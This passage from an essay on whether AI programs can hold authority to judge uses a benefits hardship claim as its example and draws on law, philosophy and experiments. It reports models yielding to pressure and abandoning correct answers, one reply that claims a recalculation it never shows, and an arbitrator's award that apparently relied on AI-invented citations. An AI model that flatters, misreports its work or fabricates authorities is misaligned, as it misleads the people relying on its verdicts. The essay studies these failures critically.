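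Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems provide the best evidence on the other side. The models had to say whether a number would pass a threshold after many rounds of simple calculation, so the researchers knew which answers were right. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its working in 70 to 91% of replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Between 85 and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side of the threshold. Sonnet gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as the critics would expect. Under a confident opposing opinion, it gave way in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one reply it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong figure.

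The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.6 full workings to defend, some correct and some with an error planted in one round. It kept wrong answers more often when given flawed workings than when given only a wrong figure, so plausibility had some effect. But under two kinds of challenge it still corrected the flawed workings in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the correct ones in only 6% and 4%. If only plausibility mattered, the correction and abandonment rates should have been close. The strong claim is therefore false for at least one model doing arithmetic. It remains open for hardship, where recalculation can't settle what "exceptional" means.

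Asking a model to defend its moral verdicts does not settle the question either. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested nine models on 200 dilemmas and asked each model critical questions chosen to fit the type of argument it had used. The models did well, and the method caught contradictions and false premises. But the graders, also language models, assessed written answers, and a plausible answer might satisfy them even if it had nothing to do with the verdict.

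What would separate the two explanations is an experiment that varies the soundness of an objection and its polish independently. The office could send a program four letters about the same refusal:

| | Clumsy | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | "carers stopped in may you put mon to fri" | A clear letter making the same point |
| **Empty** | "its not fair do it again" | A page on dignity and fair process that mentions no fact about her |

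A program will revise after the polished letters if it goes by plausibility and after the sound ones if it goes by reasons. The office should give its officers the same test, since they may also prefer well-written letters.

Testers can also refute the program's reasons one by one. Suppose it upholds its refusal because the claimant has £3,000 in savings, and she proves that the money belongs to her brother. If the program produces a new reason each time it loses the old one, its verdict does not depend on those reasons, and it is rationalising, as a human officer who did the same would be.

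If a program passes both tests and a critic still says it is only producing text, the critic is no longer predicting any mistake the program will make.

### When an interpretation counts as established

Some challenges concern the office's reading of a phrase and so affect many claimants at once. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, a September paper on AI and the humanities, Jing (2026) asks when a community may treat such a reading as settled. Jing's answer is that readers should be able to trace in the public record how the materials, the contrary evidence and any revisions constrained the conclusion. It leaves aside whether the author, human or machine, understood anything.

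Jing gives the example of a historical report whose citations are all genuine and whose facts all check out, but whose main causal claim merely repeats an earlier historian's without addressing the evidence against it. The report looks finished, but it is a mistake to treat the checks it passed as proof of its interpretation. Jing asks that people be able to return to the materials and the original judgment, distinguish levels of evidence, acknowledge failure, revise the conclusion and find somebody responsible for it.

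Suppose a program drafts guidance under which care for a relative makes hardship exceptional only if no paid care is available, and accurately cites thirty old files in support. By Jing's standard this is still only a candidate, because nobody has looked for claimants who had paid care and were in exceptional hardship anyway, and the draft does not specify what kind of case would make the office withdraw it. The carer may be such a case if the paid visits cover weekdays and her brother cannot be alone at night.

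The standard applies equally to guidance written by a committee of officers, and Jing accepts that human authors can also make a text look more settled than it is. Under Jing's "delayed closure", an office can decide today's files using the draft, as long as a good counterexample can still change the draft. This answers the objection an office might raise, that it cannot leave "exceptional" open forever while people wait for decisions.

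A record of this kind is easy to fake, since a program or a committee can add a paragraph headed "counterexamples considered" to any document. Jing acknowledges that drafts can be forged, and counts logs and version histories only if they can change the evaluation of the judgment. The argument is conceptual and includes no test, but the office can run one by submitting a real counterexample and, separately, a complaint with no substance, then seeing which of them changes the guidance. If the night-time care example changes it, the office should also go back to the carers it refused under the old wording, including those who never wrote in.

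## The authority to decide

Reopening those carers' cases would achieve nothing unless someone with the authority to cancel their debts reviewed the files. A charity's adviser might understand the guidance better than any officer and write a better letter, but the carers would still owe the money. The adviser lacks the standing to decide, which has to come from an institution or from the consent of the people the decision affects.

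### Verdicts as acts

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin studied how people do things by speaking. He observed that an umpire who gives a batsman out makes him out, and that a jury's finding makes a defendant a convicted criminal. Such acts need an accepted procedure and the right person to carry it out. If the wrong person tries, the act does not happen, which Austin called a misfire. For example, a neighbour who writes "we have waived your debt" on the office's notepaper has not waived it. If the right person acts insincerely, as when someone makes a promise they do not mean to keep, the act still happens, but Austin called it an abuse. An officer who signs a waiver without believing what it says has therefore still waived the debt.

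John Searle, a former student of Austin's, tried to explain where this power comes from. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that people collectively give things functions that their physical properties could not produce, on the pattern "X counts as Y in context C". In one of his examples, a tribe's boundary wall crumbles to a line of stones that would stop nobody, but people on both sides still treat it as the boundary. An officer's signature cancels a debt in much the same way. The pattern does not limit X to human beings. Searle also argued that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. If he was right on both points, a society could give a program authority over hardship claims even though the program understood none of them.

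In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. He imagined players who at first keep the score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once they appoint a scorer, the scorer's rulings are final. But the scorer has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, so a ruling can be both final and wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

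A decision can therefore be final without being correct. Once the claimant has run out of appeals, a refusal means she must repay the £2,400, even if the officer was wrong about hardship.

### Changing the author

A substitution test can isolate standing by keeping the words and reasons of a verdict the same, changing who gives it, and checking whether its effect changes. For example, the officer, a neighbour and a program could write identical letters waiving the debt. If only the officer's letter cancels it, the difference is standing, because all three letters are equally well reasoned.

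The test should ignore changes in how much people trust the letter. A claimant who cannot check the reasons may trust an experienced officer more than a trainee, but if both have the power to waive debts, either letter cancels her debt. Who deserves blame for a wrong verdict may also depend on who wrote the letter, but that is a question about moral agency.

Retiring does not make a judge less able, but a new ruling she signs afterward generally binds nobody. If two companies then appoint her as their arbitrator (a private judge whose decision they agree to accept), she can bind them. Judge Stephen Reinhardt had written an opinion and cast his vote in a case, but died 11 days before his court issued the decision. His reasons were the same as before, but the US Supreme Court held in *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019) that his vote could not count, because a federal judge's appointment ends at death.

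The law can also give someone authority after the event. If someone sits as a judge for years without a valid appointment, hundreds of people may divorce or pay damages because of the rulings. Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts may uphold those rulings to protect the people who relied on them. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003), the English Court of Appeal upheld the judgment of a judge who had sat in the High Court without the necessary authorisation. The court said the doctrine would not help someone who knew they had no authority. In a well-known American statement of the doctrine, from Connecticut in 1871, the test is instead whether the circumstances led people to take the person for an official, so it might protect the rulings of a deliberate impostor.

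Tennis organisers have run something like the substitution test on a machine. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that tracks the ball and calculates where it landed. In the early 2000s, broadcasters showed its results to viewers, while line judges' calls still decided the points. From 2006, tournaments let players challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye's result overrode the line judge's. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls in 2025. The technology improved over those years, but its calls came to decide points because the organisers changed the rules. At a clay-court tournament in Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark that he thought proved a ball had landed out. The electronic call stood, and the umpire gave him a warning. The system now does the job of Hart's scorer. But because a line call is a measurement, this example shows only that people can give a machine final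 authority, not that they should give one authority over hardship.

British law already allows a computer to make some benefits decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, provided that an official is responsible for operating it (Social Security Act 1998, section 2). This may or may not cover a waiver for exceptional hardship, but Parliament could settle that by adding a sentence to the law.

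### A tax letter that nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, the Federal Court of Australia (2018) had to decide whether a computer-generated letter recorded a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, which it described as including interest. The officer had not read it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more interest.

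All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not reached one. He wrongly believed that anything over $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself.

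Justice Kerr agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He argued that if the officer had dictated a letter and then signed a mistyped version without checking it, the agency could not disown it. He contrasted this with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which people could safely ignore. In Austin's terms, that demand misfires. Kerr's approach therefore requires authority, but it does not require the officer to have intended the letter's contents.

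The case decides less about machines than it might seem to, because the software only filled in a template and the parties disputed whether the officer, not the computer, had made a decision. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not fit every issue. Kerr also pointed out that some Australian statutes already make a program's decision count as the agency's. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that let computers decide on behalf of officials. She also reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in the case.

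Requiring a human mind can work against the person whose case it is, though people often assume it protects them. In *Pintarich* it protected the tax office at the expense of a man who had relied on its letter. The majority acknowledged that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare, which Kerr doubted. Suppose the benefits office's program sends the carer a waiver that no officer has read, and she spends the money on rent. On the majority's reasoning, the office might be able to say months later that nobody had decided to waive her debt. An office that lets a program write its letters should therefore commit in advance to honouring them.

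### An arbitrator's missing authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Superior Court of Quebec (2026) annulled an arbitrator's award because he had delegated part of his role to an AI tool. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million for almost three years in which it kept beds available without being paid. Its agreement with the health authority gave it 90 days to give written notice of any disagreement. It gave notice nearly three years after the authority's final refusal, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

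The court had no power to correct the arbitrator's legal mistakes. Justice Martin Sheehan noted that an award can stand even if it is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". He also rejected the argument that the deadline violated public policy, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice requirement in a construction contract. The arbitrator's conclusion may therefore have been right.

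But nobody could find the authorities that the arbitrator had relied on. One was a scholarly article, and the references for several court decisions led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator had cited one decision as an example of a time limit set by contract. Its reference resembled that of a real case about a 30-day limit, but a statute had set that limit. Sheehan inferred, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

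Sheehan gave several reasons why arbitrators may not delegate. The parties choose their arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten, and are entitled to that person's decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, and people must be able to trust the process. These reasons concern the arbitrator's position, but another concerns the quality of decisions. When people try to write down reasons for their first impression, they often discover that it was wrong. Someone who has a program write the reasons loses that check, however good the program is.

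We can learn little from the ruling about whether machines can judge, because an arbitrator who secretly passed the file to a brilliant law student would have broken the same duty. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and said an award need not fail if the AI's part in it was minor. He did list a lack of discretion among the risks of AI because, he said, programs follow "programmed logic" to a predetermined result. That describes fixed-rule software better than a language model, which can give two different answers to the same file, but the annulment did not depend on this point. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could lawfully dismiss the claim for the same reason.

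The reasons in this case were bad and also had the wrong author, so the case does not cleanly test substitution. A cleaner test would be an award with accurate citations and sound reasoning that an AI tool had written entirely. On Sheehan's reasoning, that would probably be delegation too. But the losing party might never find out, so in practice the ban mainly catches people who delegate carelessly.

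Courts have faced a similar problem with human assistants. A survey on the legal site Mondaq describes how Russia challenged the Yukos arbitration awards by arguing that the arbitrators had delegated their work to an assistant. The Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had drafted significant parts of the awards, but rejected the challenge because nobody had shown that he took part in the decisions themselves. Sheehan also allows clerks and researchers to help, but unlike the Hague court, he was willing to infer from defects in the written reasons that the arbitrator had given up part of the decision.

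### What courts and arbitration bodies allow

Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) states that AI tools can support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and does not impose duties by itself. The binding text, Article 14, requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many intended for courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. Vos points out that even Article 14 does not ban machines from advising judges.

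Quebec's judges went further in common guidelines that they published on 4 September 2026. The title of Vernier (2026), *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* ("judging is an exclusively human act"), comes from a sentence that appears twice in the guidelines. Under the guidelines, no judge may delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, however sophisticated. The Cour supérieure du Québec (2026) and the other courts describe the guidelines as recommendations in their announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

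The courts' reasons combine several versions of the uniqueness claim. According to MTL Blog's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the guidelines describe AI as having "neither judgment nor conscience" and as unable to understand the context of a case. They add that AI is not accountable and that judging is "an intrinsically human function". The claim about understanding concerns capability and needs evidence. The claim about accountability concerns responsibility, and the claim that judging is intrinsically human may be only a definition. The courts can forbid delegation without relying on any of these claims, because they can decline to let judges pass on a power the law gave to judges personally.

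The guidelines do let judges use AI for some supporting work, such as correcting text they have already written or summarising a document. Vernier reports that the courts allow AI to help with "descriptive selection", which reproduces who said what and in what order, but not with "normative selection", which picks out what is relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to apply because a two-page summary of a 200-page hardship file has to leave almost everything out. If it leaves out the phone note about the brother's nights, the program has in effect treated the note as irrelevant, and an officer who reads only the summary will not know that the note was left out.

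The Canadian Judicial Council published new guidelines for federally appointed judges on 20 October. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the guidelines class uses of AI as permitted, limited or prohibited. Judges may use AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence or identify the usual range of sentences if they verify the results independently. They may not use it to settle questions of fact or law, assess credibility or exercise discretion. The Quebec guidelines advise against using AI to analyse facts, so they appear to discourage some of what the Council allows. Judges of Quebec's Superior Court come under both sets of guidelines.

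In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment.

Arbitration bodies agree that arbitrators must not hand their decisions over to AI. Mondaq's survey covers five of these bodies, including the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, which tells arbitrators not to "relinquish their decision-making powers to AI". The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center forbids them to delegate "any part of their personal mandate". The American Arbitration Association encourages arbitrators to use AI but requires them to keep their own reasoned judgment. It also offers an AI Arbitrator for some construction disputes, and a person reviews the program's draft award.

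These positions are compatible, because the bans apply to a person whom the parties have already chosen. The situation is different when the parties choose a machine from the start. Mondaq reports an argument that nobody should be able to object later to the tribunal's make-up if the agreement expressly provided for an AI arbitrator. But some countries require arbitrators to be natural persons, and their courts might still refuse to enforce the award.

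### Consent to a machine's decision

In his August 2026 speech in Sydney, Vos called it "an essential element of the rule of law" to resist machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent. He sees no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to them, and notes that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. But he believes the right to a human judge is so entrenched that only legislation could change it. Earlier that year, in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) had described a final decision by other humans as a fundamental right, at least for people who have not accepted another method in advance. He left open whether a criminal defendant should be able to accept another method, and whether consent could extend to an appeal.

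Consent can give a verdict authority even if no one has settled whether machines can judge. Two companies could agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. But consent means little if a person cannot afford to refuse. Suppose the office offers the carer a program's decision today or an officer's in nine months, and deducts £100 a month while she waits. Waiting would cost her £900, so she would probably choose the program even if she distrusted it. Meaningful consent would require a human decision within a reasonable time and no deductions in the meantime. For her consent to be informed, she would also need to know how often appeals overturn each kind of decision.

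Vos says he finds it hardest to draw the line between decisions that machines make and decisions that they assist. He expects that a judge who receives 1,000 recommendations from a machine will approve them because of time and cost. An officer who had to sign 1,000 recommended decisions in a 37-hour week would have just over two minutes for each. The officer's signature would give each verdict authority, even though the officer had hardly taken part in reaching it. Claimants who had never consented to a machine's decision would receive one with a person's name on it. Vos's rule would protect them only if the office also limited how many files each officer could sign.

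His argument from the right to an independent and impartial tribunal also applies less directly to a benefits officer than to a judge. An officer who works for the department trying to recover its money is not independent of it. The European Court of Human Rights generally accepts first decisions by such officers if the person can then go to a proper tribunal with sufficient powers. So a program could perhaps make the first decision on hardship without breaching Article 6, even if Vos is right that a machine can probably never be a tribunal.

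### Reasons never to give a machine authority

English law did not allow women to serve as magistrates or jurors until the Sex Disqualification (Removal) Act of 1919. The Act gave women this authority without changing their ability to weigh evidence, so the earlier ban was not evidence that they lacked that ability. Similarly, a program's lack of authority to waive a debt is not evidence that it would decide badly. The comparison is limited to this point, because women had a claim to equal treatment and a program may have no claim to anything.

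There may still be good reasons never to give a machine this authority, even if it decides better than people do. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue this in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They base their case for human judges on democratic equality because they expect a case that depends on machines making mistakes to weaken. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant, and judges with that in mind. A machine cannot go to prison or fall into debt, so it can never change places with the person it judges.

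One difficulty is that human judges often cannot change places with the people they judge either. A 60-year-old judge who sentences a teenager will never be a teenager again, and a well-paid official may be very unlikely to ever claim benefits. If the mere possibility of changing places is enough, it is unclear how much that protects the claimant. If the point is that vulnerable judges take more care, it is a claim about capability, and testers could check whether officers who have been in debt judge hardship better.

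Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the relationship between citizens is what matters, whatever its effect on the verdicts. On this view, the carer can accept a refusal from a fellow citizen who lives under the same rules, because neither is above the other. A critic might suggest that a program could meet this condition if the legislators who authorised it had to submit their own cases to it. But the legislators would then share only the risk of being judged, and the carer would still be judged by a program that does not share that risk. The argument seems strongest for criminal punishment, where juries already put it into practice. It is weaker for overpayments, which are decided by specialised staff and which few people think of as a matter of self-government.

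In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to reason properly about individuals, and harm to third parties. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

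His criticism is persuasive where human officials also fail to provide what the right is supposed to secure. An officer with two minutes for each file gives claimants little chance to take part. But his alternative suits predictions better than judgments. The office can check calibration only against later events, and none of them will show whether a claimant's hardship was "exceptional". Calibration alone therefore could not justify giving a program authority over that question. One can also reject a general right and still accept narrower ones, such as a right to a human decision before the state imprisons someone.

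AI company leaders argued about a much larger transfer of authority in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told *Newsweek* that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

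A hardship waiver has features of both sides of Amodei's distinction. It is a limited task with a purpose that people have set, like driving, but it also changes what a citizen owes the state, as governing does. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take the authority back. Tennis tournaments can reinstate line judges, and a parliament that lets a program waive debts can repeal the law, unless it has also given a machine the power to decide who holds authority. Even the power to waive debts could become hard to take back if the office dismissed everyone who knew how to decide a hardship claim, so it should keep some experienced officers and have them decide real claims.

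## Moral agency and responsibility

Suppose the office lets a program decide hardship claims, and the program refuses the carer's claim because it treats nights at her brother's flat as an ordinary inconvenience. If an officer had done this, she could call the officer callous. Many people doubt that a program can be callous or kind, and conclude that it should not judge her.

They may be demanding any of three things. They may want a judge who acts for moral reasons, so that the brother's illness counts because it matters. They may want a judge who cares what happens to her. Or they may want a judge whom others can hold responsible, by demanding an explanation and blaming the judge if it is bad. An officer can meet one of these demands without the others. One who cares about claimants may waive a debt for a sentimental reason that has nothing to do with hardship, and the head of the office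 can answer for a refusal without having heard of the claimant. Anyone who makes one of these demands also has to say what follows if the judge doesn't meet it. The verdict might not be a judgment, or it might be a judgment for which the judge deserves no praise or blame.

### Moral judgment without rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog, sets out the first:

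1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues mostly defend the second premise. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgment depends on general principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, living with a relative may save one claimant rent and cost another most of her wages.

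The first premise is the weak one because it assumes that programmers write out everything a machine does. Danaher objected that machines could learn from large sets of sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise says that Purves and colleagues rely on an outdated picture of AI, and points out that a chess program can learn from experience to take account of a king's safety. If McDowell and Dancy are right, engineers have a good reason to prefer systems that learn from cases over systems that follow written rules.

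Calling a trained model's arithmetic a code, as a defender might, changes what "codify" means. McDowell was writing about rules that people could state and apply, and his argument gives no reason to think that a vast collection of numbers could not reproduce good judgment. The first premise is therefore false of systems that learn if "codify" keeps McDowell's sense, and his argument no longer supports the second premise if the word also covers a model's arithmetic.

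Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgment requires instead of rules. The possibilities they mention are conscious experience, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together. Researchers could test the last of these by giving a program a case that conflicts with a principle it has just defended, though such a test would not show whether the program is conscious.

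### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument allows that a machine might choose its targets as well as a soldier does:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the attitude of treating some fact as a reason.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. So there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill.

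Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh the objection, so it does not support an absolute ban. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues could agree that an army should use the machine and still say that something is wrong with doing so.

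Purves and colleagues support the argument mainly with the story of a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in full in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules of war allow, but he never sees the suffering of the people he kills as a reason not to kill them. Purves and colleagues expect readers to object to sending him to war, and argue that anyone who objects should also object to using autonomous weapons.

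Some of this unease may also arise because people who are indifferent to suffering often break rules when nobody is watching, and readers may find that hard to forget even though the story says he obeys. Dombrovszki replies that in an army it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions. He adds that armies want weapons without a moral sense because such weapons follow directions precisely.

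Another reply compares the machine with actual soldiers. Garry Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War as evidence of how far real soldiers fall short. About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property when it was not necessary.

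Suppose two officers in the benefits office always reach the same verdicts from the same facts. One takes account of the brother's illness because she cares what happens to him. The other is clever but indifferent, and decides accurately because accuracy gets him promoted. Both base their verdicts on facts that matter, as judgment requires, and testers can check this by changing the facts. Only the first officer is moved by those facts because they matter. Most people would think less of the second, but the office would not reopen his files for that reason. Both officers have judged, though their different motives affect how much credit they deserve for their verdicts.

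The motive can matter when circumstances change. If a manager starts rewarding refusals, the ambitious officer will probably refuse more claimants. Some programs would probably respond to the same incentive, as models did in the experiments by Gema and colleagues.

The third step of the argument has become harder to defend since 2015, when Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons that could not hold a conversation. A language model can cite the brother's illness as a reason and change its verdict when told he has recovered. The model may have beliefs if a belief is any internal state that represents how things are and guides what a system does. But if beliefs require consciousness, comparing verdicts will not show whether it has them. The existence of systems that learn therefore refutes the first argument but not the second, which now depends on a disputed theory of what it takes to have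 a reason.

### Caring about the world

Brian Cantwell Smith treated caring as part of judgment. He used "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations without being committed to whether the world is as they represent it. He held that a judge must be able to tell the world from a representation of it and "must care about the difference" (quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). He thought most computer systems represent the world in ways that matter to people, but that nothing matters to the systems themselves.

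Suppose the hardship file contains a care plan that lists paid visits on weekdays. A system that only reckons will work from the plan. A judge in Smith's sense will remember that the plan describes somebody's week and may be out of date, and will want to check that it is current before refusing a household that needs the money. Testers could put an outdated care plan in the file and see who asks whether it is still current. If a program asked as reliably as good officers do, Smith could still say that nothing matters to it. But he would need to explain why its verdicts were not judgments, since its lack of commitment would no longer be causing the mistakes he feared.

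Zeynep Pamuk, who found Smith's ideal too demanding even for people, also argues that it rests on an existentialist view of ethics that he never defends. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best results, would say that a machine with enough data and calculating power could find that act without caring about anything. Pamuk suggests that people may not need AI to be committed to their survival if its reckoning is good enough at ensuring it. This is a fair objection to treating Smith's ideal as the only standard. But even a utilitarian needs the data to be true, so they should want a machine that checks the care plan.

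There is some evidence that people can judge moral questions without caring much about the answers. In 2010 Maaike Cima and two colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, who judged them much as other people did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. But the offenders' answers had no consequences for them, so the study provides little evidence about how an indifferent person would decide a carer's request when refusing it would save an afternoon's work.

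Chakravarti thinks jurors need to feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person. She contrasts the quantity of uncertainty, which an AI tool can calculate, with its quality, which jurors must attend to. A juror's doubt may mean that the jury needs to talk more, or that the evidence is too weak to convict. Similarly, an officer may have doubt that a missing page would remove, or doubt about what "exceptional" means. A program could also respond differently to these two kinds of doubt, and testers could check whether it does.

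Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge and punish because they believed that only God should. Whitman also suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by letting twelve people share the responsibility. This history complicates her argument, because it suggests that some of the rules she values developed to make judging easier to bear, and a juror who shares the burden with eleven others may feel it less. If feeling the burden makes jurors more careful, their decisions should show it. But the feeling might be valuable even when it changes no verdict, and then the reason for wanting it must be something other than better judgment, such as what jurors owe the defendant.

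### Whether a machine's verdict denies respect

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people are owed a human decision in some high-stakes cases, even if a machine would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are due simply because they are persons. When a judge sentences someone to life in prison, respect requires that somebody understand what the sentence means for that particular person's life and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and an official who only passes on a machine's answer does not do it.

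This differs from the claim that moral judgment is "constitutively personal", because Susienka accepts that the machine's verdict may be correct but argues that the machine still wrongs the person. Susienka also thinks that people lose something when they hand such decisions over, because they stop exercising responsibility for their own society.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of the life they take. On this view, an army that sends a machine to kill them violates the terms on which they gave up that right. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* adds that people can feel mercy and choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. Unlike the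 rest of the argument, this point is partly about behaviour, because engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire in some cases where the law allows an attack, though not to do so out of compassion.

Part of Susienka's case depends on how machines work. The article objects that machines judge people by statistics about others like them, such as people in the same postcode. That is a good objection to a risk score built from a few categories, but it is less clear that it applies to a program that reads the carer's letter and takes account of her brother's night-time needs. Officers also compare claimants with others they have met.

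The rest of the argument does not depend on accuracy, but it seems to imply that the office fails to respect the carer even if a program waives her debt within a minute. She may find this hard to believe. The argument is more persuasive when the verdict imposes something terrible, such as prison. Human deciders can also fail to show respect. An officer who signs a refusal after two minutes has not borne much moral weight, so an office that accepts Susienka's argument should give officers time to read the file and explain the decision to the claimant. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it. A survey could show how many claimants would feel slighted by a machine's verdict, but not whether that feeling would be justified.

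### Judges who cannot be sued and companies that can

In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl thought she was having her appendix removed. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. The US Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that Stump was immune because approving the request was a judicial act. The Roman judges who had to compensate the people they wronged did not have this immunity.

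Stump's case shows that someone can judge, even badly, without being legally liable for the verdict. It does not show that a judge can do without moral responsibility, because people could still blame him. Someone who thinks a judge must be open to blame can say that Stump escaped the legal consequences but still deserved the criticism.

Companies are a harder case for the view that only a human can be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent with judgments of its own. Suppose three officers sit on a hardship panel, and the office waives a debt only if repayment would cause hardship and the claimant's circumstances are exceptional.

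| | Would repayment cause hardship? | Are her circumstances exceptional? | Waive the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and follows the result, it will waive the debt, although two of its three members think it should not. The verdict still follows from the panel's own findings. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes. These criteria do not include having a body or feelings.

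A critic can reply that companies meet these conditions only because they consist of people who can understand and care. So List and Pettit's argument shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human, but it leaves open whether the agent must include humans. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively argued that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents. He suggested that until then, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody else takes on the liability.

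Yang argues in *Against Moral Deference* that advanced machines could meet a condition of control but would fail a condition of knowledge, which requires perceiving what matters morally in a particular case. If perceiving means picking out the morally relevant facts, researchers have begun to test it, and Kilov and colleagues found that some models do this about as well as lay people. But those tests cannot settle whether Yang is right if perceiving means consciously experiencing the facts as morally important.

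### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would leave some harms with nobody responsible for them. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
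3. So neither of them is responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, so nobody is.

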